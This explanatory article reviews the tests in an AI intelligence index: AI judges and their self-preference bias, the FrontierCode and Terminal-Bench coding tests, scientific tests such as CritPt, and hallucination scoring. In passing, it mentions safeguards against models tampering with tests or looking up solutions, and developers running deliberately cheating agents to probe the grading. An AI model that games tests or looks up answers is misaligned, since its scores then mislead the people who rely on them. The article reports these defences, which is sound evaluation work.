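| What the model receives | Extracted text of every page, plus page images if the model accepts them | The original PDF, through the developer's own document feature |
| Judge | GPT-5.6 Luna (medium) | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Attempts per task | 5 | 5 |

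Artificial Analysis avoids the developers' document features because those features are products built on top of the model and their workings are hidden. Its version comes closer to measuring the model alone, while Surge AI's is closer to what customers get when they upload a file. The choice matters most for tables and floor plans, where extracted text can lose the layout needed to understand it.

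Meta's Muse Wonder Full led with 33% when version 5 was released, and Gemini 4 Neon led with 33.4% in late November. On Surge AI's *GDP.pdf Leaderboard*, GPT-6.1 Sol was first with 35%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra (34.2%) and Muse Wonder Full (33.2%). That leaderboard's best score in July was 30.7%, so progress has been much slower than on AutomationBench.

### How far to trust AI judges

AI judges grade tests worth 60% of the index, so their mistakes affect much more than the office-work results. Researchers have studied whether the judges agree with human experts and whether they favour their own work.

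AI judges agree fairly well with human experts on narrow yes-or-no criteria. *PRBench* (2025) had AI judges and two experts mark answers to 101 professional tasks. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two OpenAI models reached about 0.60 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.54. The experts reached only 0.59 with each other, so a perfect match with them is not a realistic standard for an AI judge. In *LexRubric* (2026), an AI judge agreed with three legal experts on 79% of individual criteria.

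Broader judgments are less dependable. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), the older model GPT-4o graded AI-written answers to a Polish legal examination. It matched the human examiners fairly well on style but not on legal substance. It scored the best and worst answers only 5 points apart, while the examiners scored a strong answer 29 points above the weakest.

*BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, found that a newer judge's average marks were almost identical to those of human reviewers. The judge and reviewers agreed least on presentation and form, which resembles one of the three measures in AA-Briefcase. The judge's marks for correct results also correlated less closely with the reviewers' when an AI model had written the answer (0.62, against 0.76 for human answers). That is a concern for the index, where AI models write all the answers the judges mark.

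Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own work, is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores with reference judgments of quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how different judges rank the same medical answers. All eight judges favoured their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher, out of eight, than the other judges did. In *UDA* (2025), self-preference ranged from −38% to +90% across judges on a single test, so some judges rated their own answers more harshly than other judges did.

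Detailed criteria do not remove self-preference bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it in rubric marks for code and health advice, and it was stronger when a judge recognised its own output.

Hiding the models' names only partly prevents judges from favouring their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story requirements that carried no trace of writing style. The judges gave higher marks to anything labelled as their own, whoever had made it, but showed no self-preference when names were hidden. Office documents do have a recognisable style, so a judge may still favour familiar work when it sees no name.

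A mixed panel reduces the effect of such bias on the ranking. Suppose each judge picks its own developer's work in 60% of comparisons between equally good submissions. If a Claude model were the only judge, Anthropic would gain about 70 Elo points. On the mixed panel, Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI would disappear, because the two judges' preferences cancel out. Against Meta, which has no judge on the panel, Anthropic would win 53% of such comparisons and gain about 23 Elo points, or less than 0.2 index points.

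On AA-Briefcase in early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 82 points ahead of Muse Wonder Full, the best model from a developer without a judge. By the same reasoning, the Claude judge would have to pick Claude's work in roughly 85% of even matches for bias alone to produce that gap. This simple calculation treats the combined rating as a single comparison, but it suggests that most of Anthropic's lead is real. OpenAI's results also support this, since it has as many judges as Anthropic but no model in the top 15. Smaller gaps are weaker evidence of a real difference, particularly when only one of the two developers has a judge.

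A mixed panel can't remove errors that all its judges share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families and found that their mistakes overlapped so much that extra judges added almost nothing. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that mixing families did not by itself make errors independent. If all three judges on a panel prefer longer or more polished documents, rotating them will not correct the ranking. Greater agreement among judges doesn't prove that they are right, either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made AI judges agree more with one another but not with people.

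Outside AA-Briefcase, all the AI judges in the index are OpenAI models. GDP.pdf offers a rough check for bias towards OpenAI's models, because Surge AI grades the same tasks with a Google model. GPT-6 Astra scored 34.2% with the Google judge and 33.2% with the OpenAI judge that Artificial Analysis used in September. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.7% and 28.2% respectively. Both models therefore scored slightly lower with the OpenAI judge. The two versions also present the documents differently, so the comparison does not isolate the judge's effect, but it shows no sign of a large bias on this test.

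## Tests of coding

Code is easier to mark automatically than an office report, because running a program shows whether it works. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which makes up 10% of the index, relies entirely on such tests. FrontierCode 2.0, which makes up 15%, also assesses whether the people responsible for a piece of software would accept the new code. Working code often falls short of that standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models with high scores on older coding tests often produced changes that human maintainers would have rejected.

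### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and trains its own coding models, released FrontierCode 2.0 on the same day as version 5 of the index. The test's 132 tasks come from open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change and a small group of maintainers decides what to accept. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 maintainers built tasks from their projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The model receives the project's repository (its code and related files) and a request for a change.

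The requests are deliberately incomplete. For contrast, Cognition quotes a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. That prompt names the algorithm, lists features the model can ignore and gives the library version that the results must match. It also requires the replacement to run at least 5,000 times as fast as NetworkX on pairs of random networks with 300 nodes.

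A FrontierCode prompt has a short description of the task and the project's general rules on testing, formatting and style. In the first version, the descriptions were about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, an older coding test. The model has to read the code to work out the rest, such as which existing functions to reuse and what else the change will affect.

Some criteria test thoroughness. A prompt may describe a bug in one part of a program when the same bug also exists in a related part, and the model has to find and fix both. In another task, involving Mock Service Worker, a JavaScript library that intercepts network requests, Claude Opus 5.5 fixed the bug but failed because it skipped a cleanup step.

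Incomplete requests are realistic, because few people write a full specification before asking for a bug fix. But the model can't ask the maintainer for clarification, as a human contributor could, so it loses credit for reasonable guesses that turn out to be wrong as well as for careless omissions.

### How FrontierCode marks a change

The maintainers wrote the marking criteria in advance and do not read the models' submissions, although 杨 reported that they score each change themselves. For each criterion, the maintainer decided its weight and whether it is blocking, meaning that the maintainer would not accept a change that failed it. The code must work, but a limit on speed or on which files the model may edit can also be blocking. Non-blocking criteria cover qualities such as readability and style.

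Lu and colleagues describe six ways of checking a submission, and Cognition says version 2.0 largely keeps their method.

| What the check covers | How it works | The change passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Runs hidden tests on the changed program | All tests pass |
| Behaviour on open-ended tasks | An AI model first adapts the tests or the program so that differences such as function names don't matter | The adapted tests pass |
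| Existing features, formatting and build | Runs a command in the project | The command reports no error |
| The model's own tests | Runs them on the original, broken program | The tests fail |
| Scope | Checks which files changed and by how much, sometimes with an AI model | The change stays within the limits |
| Code quality | An AI judge reads the change against a written instruction | The judge's score reaches a threshold |

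The fourth check runs the model's new test on the old code, where it must fail because the bug is still there. Many projects require contributors to add a test with every bug fix, and without this check a model could satisfy that rule with a test that always passes.

Artificial Analysis uses GPT-6 Luna at medium effort as the AI judge. An attempt that fails any blocking check scores zero, and any other attempt earns the weighted share of the criteria it meets. An attempt also scores zero if a scanner of the model's recorded actions finds that the model looked up the solution. The scanner is needed because the projects are public, and a real fix for the same problem may be online.

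Suppose a model makes three attempts at a task. Two pass every blocking check and earn 90% and 80% of the available credit. The third is just as good in other ways but fails one blocking check, so it scores 0. The three scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0, which average 0.57. The test result is the average over all 132 tasks.

A score of 46% means that at least 46% of the model's attempts passed every blocking check, because no attempt can earn more than full credit. If the passing attempts earned 85% of the credit on average, 54% of attempts must have passed. The score is therefore not the share of the model's changes that maintainers would accept.

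### When working code fails

Lu and colleagues published a task from the first version that shows how strict the marking can be. The task uses jsonschema, a C++ program that prints warnings from many places in its code. The model must write one function, LOG_WARNING, that adds "warning:" to a message and sends it to standard error, the channel for diagnostic messages. It must then use this function for every warning in the program.

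When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and wrote the rest directly to standard error. The user sees the same text either way, but one blocking criterion requires the whole message to go through the function, so the attempt scores zero.

The maintainer has a practical reason for the rule. If someone later makes LOG_WARNING save warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will reach it. Many programmers would agree that this is poor design, but some would accept the change and tidy it up later. FrontierCode scores therefore partly reflect how well a model anticipates the judgment of particular maintainers.

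The standard may also be higher than the one the projects apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project accepted, up from 60% in the first version. Some differences probably arise because tasks combine several past changes or start from a new request. But Cognition reports that its reviews often found overlooked cases in the accepted code, and one automated review found a security vulnerability. Some changes that maintainers accepted might fail the test.

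Cognition took several steps to make the marking fair. Each task's author tried to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference to check that it would pass. The author also wrote four solutions with scores spread between 0% and 100%, to show that the criteria separated good work from mediocre work. A Cognition researcher reviewed every task. According to the company's own analysis, the first version accepted wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro did.

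GPT-6 Luna, the judge, scored only 25.2% when it took the same test, according to 杨. Its low score is less of a concern because it checks a change against one specific instruction at a time, which is easier than writing the change. Many of the criteria also rely on ordinary tests that need no judge. An Anthropic model leads, so a bias toward OpenAI's models can't explain the top result.

### FrontierCode scores

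When version 5 appeared, Artificial Analysis reported a score of 46% for Claude Opus 5.5, followed by GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, all at 42%. The lead of four percentage points is equivalent to full marks on about five of the 132 tasks and adds 0.6 points to the index score. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, scored 28%. Its shortfall is part of the wider gap between open-weight and proprietary models.

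The table shows results from Cognition's own tests on FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0 beside the available results from Artificial Analysis. Cognition lists each model at its best-performing effort setting.

| Model | Version 1.1, Cognition | Version 2.0, Cognition | Version 2.0, Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 42% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | – |
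| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 25.7% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 28% (edition 1017) |

These eight models lie within 11 percentage points of each other on version 1.1, but their scores span 28 points on version 2.0. The two leaders lost about 10 points each, while the others lost between 19 and 27. Cognition made the new version, and its own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth.

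The new tasks are larger than those in version 1.1, with reference solutions that change on average 67% more files and 89% more lines of code. The tasks also come from a wider range of projects and include security fixes and work on making programs faster.

The marking rule may also explain some of the wider range, because the new tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. Suppose one model meets each blocking criterion 97% of the time and another 93%, and that the criteria are independent. Increasing the number of blocking criteria per task from seven to ten would lower the first model's pass rate from 81% to 74% and the second's from 60% to 48%, widening the gap between them by about 5 percentage points.

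### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench gives a model a computer that it operates by typing commands. Stanford University researchers, the Laude Institute and a community of volunteers develop the test. *Terminal-Bench*, a paper by Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, presented it as a set of hard, realistic tasks. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks in areas such as software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training and security. The tasks go well beyond ordinary programming. When the developers rebuilt the test for version 3.0, they included tasks that required models to produce chip designs, mathematical proofs, engineering drawings and music scores.

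Artificial Analysis gives the model up to 500 steps per attempt. An attempt succeeds only if it passes all of the task's automatic tests. The tests run in a separate container (an isolated software environment) that receives the files the model produced. This makes it much harder for a model to pass by tampering with the tests.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led at release with 67%, did much worse on FrontierCode. One possible explanation is that the model is better at carrying out detailed instructions than at inferring what a maintainer wants, but the two tests also differ in subject matter and harness.

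Version 4.0 is the third release since May. Version 2.1, which the index used over the summer, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. Some tasks relied on outside software that had since changed. Others allowed too little time or computing power for a valid solution, or had tests that contradicted the instructions. In one example from Terminal-Bench (2026), the instructions specified a database query in PostgreSQL, but the tests were written for Spark SQL, a different dialect. After the repairs, every task had at least one successful attempt.

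By then the top scores were nearing the maximum, so version 3.0 introduced 74 harder tasks. Terminal-Bench reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 to 12.7 percentage points. During review, the developers also looked for weaknesses in the automatic tests by running agents that tried to cheat.

Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench was mostly a clean-up of version 3.0. Its developers say they removed eight tasks: two that models always solved, two that models refused to attempt, two with public solutions, and two with quality or compatibility problems. They changed the instructions, environments or tests of another 19. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach.

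The change from version 2.1 reorders the models as well as lowering their scores. The figures below come from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |
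| SWE-1.7 | 81.5% | 7.6% |

The first six models score within 5 percentage points of each other on the old version. On the new one, GPT-6 Astra's score is almost three times Grok 4.6's, and SWE-2 drops from first place to fourth.

### What the harness contributes

Every score in this category measures a model and a harness together. Artificial Analysis uses the same harness for all models on a given test, which makes the comparison fairer.

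The Terminal-Bench developers did the opposite for their version 3.0 results, running OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in those companies' own coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, and Grok 4.5 in Cursor's agent. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from another developer, also ran in Claude Code and scored 5.1%. It may have been at a disadvantage because Anthropic built Claude Code for its own models, but a single result can't show how much that mattered.

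One way a harness can affect the score is through its handling of memory. Some harnesses summarise the earlier part of a long session to make room for new work. As Artificial Analysis configures it for Terminal-Bench, mini-swe-agent never does this, so the model always sees the full record of what it has done and loses no details to a summary. However, a model that can take in only a limited amount of text may run out of space on a long task.

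Limits on steps and output can also affect scores. On version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions than Claude Fable 5 but wrote less text, and the two had almost the same score. A tight step limit would therefore be more likely to hurt GPT-5.6 Sol, and a tight text limit Claude Fable 5. On version 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes failed because it exceeded its output limit. The developers had left a setting for longer outputs switched off, and they acknowledge that turning it on might have helped.

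Computing resources can have the same effect. In version 2.0, eight tasks had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. The developers set the limits for version 4.0 by first running the tasks with far more resources than needed, then choosing limits high enough not to affect the scores.

Comparing the FrontierCode 2.0 scores from Cognition and Artificial Analysis gives a rough check on how much the test set-up matters. The scores differ by less than one percentage point for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, so the ranking of these three models does not seem to depend on who ran the test. Artificial Analysis scored DeepSeek V4.1 Flash almost 9 points higher than Cognition did, which is worth 1.3 index points. It tested the edition labelled 1017, so the difference may be due to an update to the model, the harness, or both.

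According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the published FrontierCode 1.1 results come from several harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin, and the main chart shows each model at its best effort setting. A difference between two models in that chart may partly be a difference between two coding products. To measure the effect of the harness, a tester would have to run the same model on the same tasks in two harnesses and keep everything else unchanged, and the published results do not include this comparison.

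Artificial Analysis has a separate Coding Agent Index, which uses FrontierCode 1.1. Its results do not count towards the Intelligence Index and are not directly comparable with FrontierCode 2.0 scores. In Cognition's own tests, Gemini 4 Argon scored 21 percentage points lower on version 2.0 than on version 1.1.

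## Tests of scientific work

The Science category has two tests. In Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which makes up 15% of the index, a model does computational research by typing commands, as in the programming tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. In CritPt v2, which makes up 10%, the model solves a theoretical physics problem that has a definite answer.

### Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1

Researchers at Stanford University led the development of this test, together with the Terminal-Bench team and scientists from many fields. Terminal-Bench asked contributors for the computational workflows that natural scientists run in their laboratories. The finished test also covers mathematics and engineering.

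According to Terminal-Bench's announcement, reviewers approved 464 of 920 task proposals, contributors submitted 386 tasks for review, and 70 reached the first release. Specialists checked that each task was scientifically valid and realistic, technical reviewers checked its construction and automatic tests, and another reviewer made a final quality check. The reviewers also rejected tasks that leading models solved easily. As with GDP.pdf, this selection makes the tasks harder than ordinary work in the field.

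The tasks include statistical analysis, simulation, theorem proving, image reconstruction and sensor calibration. One of the chemistry tasks Snorkel AI lists concerns internal coordinates, which describe a molecule by its bond lengths and angles instead of each atom's position.

The model starts each attempt with written instructions and a computer. It typically inspects the files, writes a program, runs it and reads the output before choosing its next command. Artificial Analysis stops any command after 30 seconds, so the model has to run a long simulation in the background and check on it later. It has up to 1,000 steps, twice the limit on Terminal-Bench 4.0, to produce what the task requires, such as a dataset, a proof or a working program. As on Terminal-Bench 4.0, an attempt succeeds only if it passes every automatic test.

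This rule can be harsh. Suppose a task requires a model to fit a curve to measurements and estimate the uncertainty. A model that fits the curve correctly but gets the uncertainty wrong scores zero, although a scientist could still use most of its work. But a scientist who didn't notice the mistake might publish it.

The attempts are also long. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* shows that Claude Opus 5.5 used 8.7 billion tokens on the 70 tasks, or about 41 million per attempt with three attempts per task. Most of these tokens are probably repeats, because an agent usually rereads the record of its work at every step.

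### CritPt and the faults in its first version

CritPt is short for "Complex Research using Integrated Thinking – Physics Test". Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Illinois led its development. Epoch AI describes the problems as modelled on entry-level research projects, not textbook exercises. The problems cover about a dozen fields, including astrophysics, quantum physics, fluid dynamics and biophysics.

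The original set had 71 problems, one of which served as an example. The developers also split them into about 190 smaller steps, but the index counts only complete problems and gives no credit for partial solutions.

Each answer is a number, a formula or a Python function. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, a conference abstract, the developers call the answers "guess-resistant". A function, for example, has to return the right values for a series of test inputs, so a lucky guess is unlikely to pass. The developers' server grades the answers automatically and has to treat equivalent answers as the same even when they are written differently, such as 2π√(L/g) and √(4π²L/g) for the period of a pendulum.

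The first results suggested that AI models were very poor at this kind of physics. The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved 9.1% of the problems in an early evaluation. When CritPt was added to the index in January 2026, several models solved none, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

Hugging Face's *physics-intern* describes a system in which several AI agents take different roles and criticise each other's work at every stage. The system raised the score of the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 from 8% to 21.4%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 31.4%, the highest result at the time.

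By September, some physicists suspected that the test was lowering the scores. John Sous of Yale University and six co-authors had experts examine the problems, reference solutions and models' answers in six physics benchmarks. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) attributes most of the audited answers marked wrong to faults in the benchmarks, such as ambiguous questions, wrong reference solutions and grading errors. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), only 12 of 250 answers marked wrong were genuine physics errors.

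The experts repaired or excluded the faulty questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 32% on CritPt, then solved 94.4% of the 54 remaining CritPt problems. The corrected figure overstates the improvement because it counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt would score about 94% on that measure. On CMT-Benchmark, another of the six tests, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. These two figures are easier to compare because both are averages over four attempts.

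An audit that focuses on answers marked wrong is also more likely to find unfair failures than undeserved passes, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high. But with only 12 genuine errors in 250, the original scores must have considerably understated the models' abilities.

### Version 2 and its hard subset

In October, the CritPt developers released a second version with 70 problems. They and other physicists had corrected errors, typos and statements that left out necessary information, which are among the faults the audit found.

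Models now work in an offline sandbox with standard Python packages for numerical calculation, algebra and plotting. A model can use them to evaluate a difficult integral or check a formula against a simulation. Every response uses one of the model's 50 turns, whether or not it runs code. The model finishes by submitting its derivation and answer. An attempt scores zero if the model runs out of turns, uses its whole output allowance on reasoning, or triggers its provider's safety filter.

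Artificial Analysis runs all 70 problems, but the index leaves out the 30 that seven frontier models each solved in all five attempts. This selection is fixed, so the index scores new models on the same 40.

The name "hard subset" is slightly misleading. Seven models tried each problem five times, and a problem was kept if any of the 35 attempts failed. Even if every model had a 98% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one failure. Some of the 40 problems may therefore be easy for the best models.

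The selection also raises the share of any faulty problems that remain. Models will almost never match a wrong reference answer, so the rule will rarely remove a problem that has one. If two of the 70 problems were still faulty, they would make up 3% of the full set but 5% of the hard subset, and a physicist who answered every problem correctly would score 95% on that subset.

### Scores on the two tests

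The table combines scores that Artificial Analysis published when it released version 5 with results from the Snorkel AI leaderboard. For the leaderboard results, GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. All results are at max effort except GPT-6 Astra's CritPt score, which is at high effort.

| Model | Terminal-Bench-Science, Artificial Analysis | Terminal-Bench-Science, developer's own agent | CritPt v2 hard subset |
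|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 68.1% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 63.3% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58% | – | 69% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 34% | – | 45% |

Claude Opus 5.5 leads the overall index but neither of these tests. GPT-6.1 Sol, 3 points behind it overall, scores about two thirds of an index point more in the Science category, entirely because of CritPt. GPT-6 Astra's 72% was the highest CritPt score of any model at any setting, so more reasoning at max effort did not improve its result. At max effort, it may have reached its output limit more often, or the difference may be chance.

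On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4 to 5 percentage points higher in their developers' own agents than in the common harness. The gains are similar, so the common harness doesn't seem to favour either model. Chance could also explain part of gains this small.

Scores on this test have risen quickly. When Terminal-Bench announced it in August, Claude Opus 5 led with 30.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 22.4%. Claude Opus 5.5, released two months after Claude Opus 5, more than doubled its predecessor's score using the same agent.

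The choice of tasks may have contributed to this rise. The reviewers used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether a task was hard enough, and tasks that those two models fail may be easier for others. But no other model outscored either of them in August, so the newer models' lead must mostly reflect real improvement on this kind of work.

Revising CritPt's problems has changed scores more than any new model has. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 32% on the original problems in September and 72% on the hardest 40 of the revised problems in October. If it also solved the 30 easier problems every time, it would score 84% on the full set. Leaving out the easier problems lowers scores and widens the gaps between models.

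Correcting the problems and giving models access to Python both contributed to the jump, and no published comparison separates their effects. The corrections probably mattered more, given the results of the audit. Artificial Analysis still runs the original test separately, without a harness. Its *CritPt Benchmark* page lists a top score of only 35.7%, from Claude Fable 5.2, which was released in November.

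The scores in the table predate the November regrade for version 5.0.1 of the index. Artificial Analysis's version history doesn't list which scores changed or by how much. If the regrade reversed a model's result on one problem in all five attempts, its CritPt score would move by 2.5 percentage points and its index score by a quarter of a point. A few such corrections could matter at the top, where one point separated the two leading models at launch.

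### How much of science the tests cover

The Science category is weighted heavily towards physics. The next table divides the weight of Terminal-Bench-Science among its five fields in proportion to the number of tasks in each, and counts CritPt as physical science.

| Field | Terminal-Bench-Science tasks | CritPt problems | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 17 | 40 | 13.6% |
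| Life sciences | 19 | – | 4.1% |
| Mathematical sciences | 17 | – | 3.6% |
| Engineering sciences | 9 | – | 1.9% |
| Earth sciences | 8 | – | 1.7% |

The physical sciences account for more than half of the category, and the life sciences for about a sixth. The Science score is therefore less useful to a biologist choosing a model than to a theoretical physicist. The mix of fields in Terminal-Bench-Science also depends on which researchers volunteered and whose tasks passed review, not on how much work scientists do in each field.

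Each field has too few tasks for its results to rank models. In August, Claude Fable 5 led the mathematical sciences with 33.3%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 31.4%. The field has 17 tasks, each attempted three times, so the two models had 17 and 16 successes in 51 attempts. In the engineering sciences, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 tied for second place with four successes each in 27 attempts.

Both tests need results that a computer can check, which excludes much of what scientists do, and neither involves laboratory or field work. The developers of Terminal-Bench-Science want agents to take over demanding and time-consuming workflows so that scientists can spend more time defining questions, forming hypotheses and interpreting results.

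CritPt problems specify what to calculate, so they don't test the ability to choose a problem, which is often the hardest part of research. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) gives the example of Robert Laughlin, who set out in 1983 to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, which involves vast numbers of interacting electrons. No computer could calculate this directly, so Laughlin guessed a formula for the electrons' collective state that had the right symmetry and limiting behaviour. He later received a Nobel Prize for it.

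Sous also finds that models working on a research project still lose track of earlier results, make inconsistent choices and struggle to identify the next useful step. Terminal-Bench-Science may reveal some of these weaknesses, because a model can take hundreds of steps and has to keep its work consistent. But every task has a fixed goal, so the model never has to decide whether the goal is worth pursuing.

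These limits matter less to someone who wants an assistant for well-defined work. A model that completes 63% of difficult research workflows without help could save a scientist a lot of time, if the scientist can tell which results are wrong. The benchmark uses automatic tests to check results, but a scientist working on a new research question won't have those tests.

Artificial Analysis runs FrontierPhysics, a test outside the index that covers more of the research process. Agents review the literature, run simulations or analyses, and submit their results with a manuscript.

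## Tests of knowledge and of admitting ignorance

The General category makes up the last quarter of the index. Its two tests consist of short questions that a model must answer without web search or other tools. AA-Omniscience v1.1 (15%) measures how much a model knows and how often it gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. HLE-Diamond (10%) has difficult academic questions and gives no credit for declining.

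### AA-Omniscience v1.1

The test has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how Artificial Analysis built the first version. An AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 took facts from authoritative publications and turned them into questions with short, exact answers. It then revised or discarded questions that were ambiguous or depended on a particular text. For example, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a Privy Council case from 2020. The company also tried the questions on models from several laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough.

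Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 might favor OpenAI's models. In the first results, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy with Grok 4, a model from another company, so those results don't show whether OpenAI's models have an advantage.

Under the instructions, the model should give only the answer, or say it doesn't know, which is better than being wrong. An AI judge then assigns one of four grades. The table uses a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8.

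| Grade | Example answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 | 1 |
| Partially correct | 25 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 28.0 | −1 |
| Not attempted | The model says it isn't certain of the value | 0 |

Under the grading instructions for the first version, "1.5" is a wrong answer if the reference is version 1.5.0 of a program. A model that says it doesn't know but mentions the right name as a possibility gets "not attempted". The instructions are inconsistent about rounding. An answer of "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28 million.

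The choice of judge can also affect the score. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a net score of 40 on the first version. The accuracy and hallucination rate it published for the model in September imply a score of 43. The company had changed judges on several short-answer tests in August, which may explain the difference.

### Net score and hallucination rate

Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. Jackson and colleagues define the two main measures as follows:

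Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores 0. Partially correct answers count in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not as hallucinations.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11% for that model. The model therefore answered about 1,740 of the 3,000 questions correctly. Of the other 1,260, it gave wrong answers to 11%, or about 139. Subtracting these from the correct answers and dividing by 3,000 gives a net score of 53.4%. The published score is 54, and rounding in the published percentages explains the difference.

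The next table compares three models at their highest listed effort settings. The shares of wrong answers and the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 |

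Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 220 more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gave about 380 more wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra at max effort had the same hallucination rate as Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Carbon's lower rate adds about 2 points to its index score, enough to affect which model ranks first.

A model with a hallucination rate of 50% can get far fewer than half of its answers wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 answered most questions correctly, so only about a fifth of the answers it gave were wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the share was about 7%. Both shares would probably be lower in everyday use, because Artificial Analysis chose difficult questions.

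### Why a model that knows more can have a worse rate

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions, answers 500 correctly, gets 100 wrong and declines 400. Its hallucination rate is the 100 wrong answers divided by the 500 questions it did not answer correctly, or 20%. A new version correctly answers 200 of the questions that the old one declined, and nothing else changes. Its hallucination rate rises to 33%, because the same 100 wrong answers are now divided by only 300. The new version is better, and its net score rises from 40 to 60.

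Knowledge and willingness to guess often change together. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. On 6,000 questions, the newer model gave about 108 more correct answers and 108 more wrong ones, so the net scores were level. By shrinking the denominator, the extra correct answers alone would have raised the hallucination rate by only about 3 percentage points, so most of the 9-point increase came from the extra wrong answers.

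Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. Its correct and wrong answers together make up 91.0% of all questions, which leaves 2.4% partially correct. If the partially correct answers counted as wrong, its hallucination rate would be about 80%.

A low hallucination rate is not enough to make a model useful. In September, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate on the first version, 1%. A model that small knows few of the answers, so it can only reach that rate by declining nearly all the other questions. This is a good reason for the index to give accuracy twice the weight of the hallucination rate.

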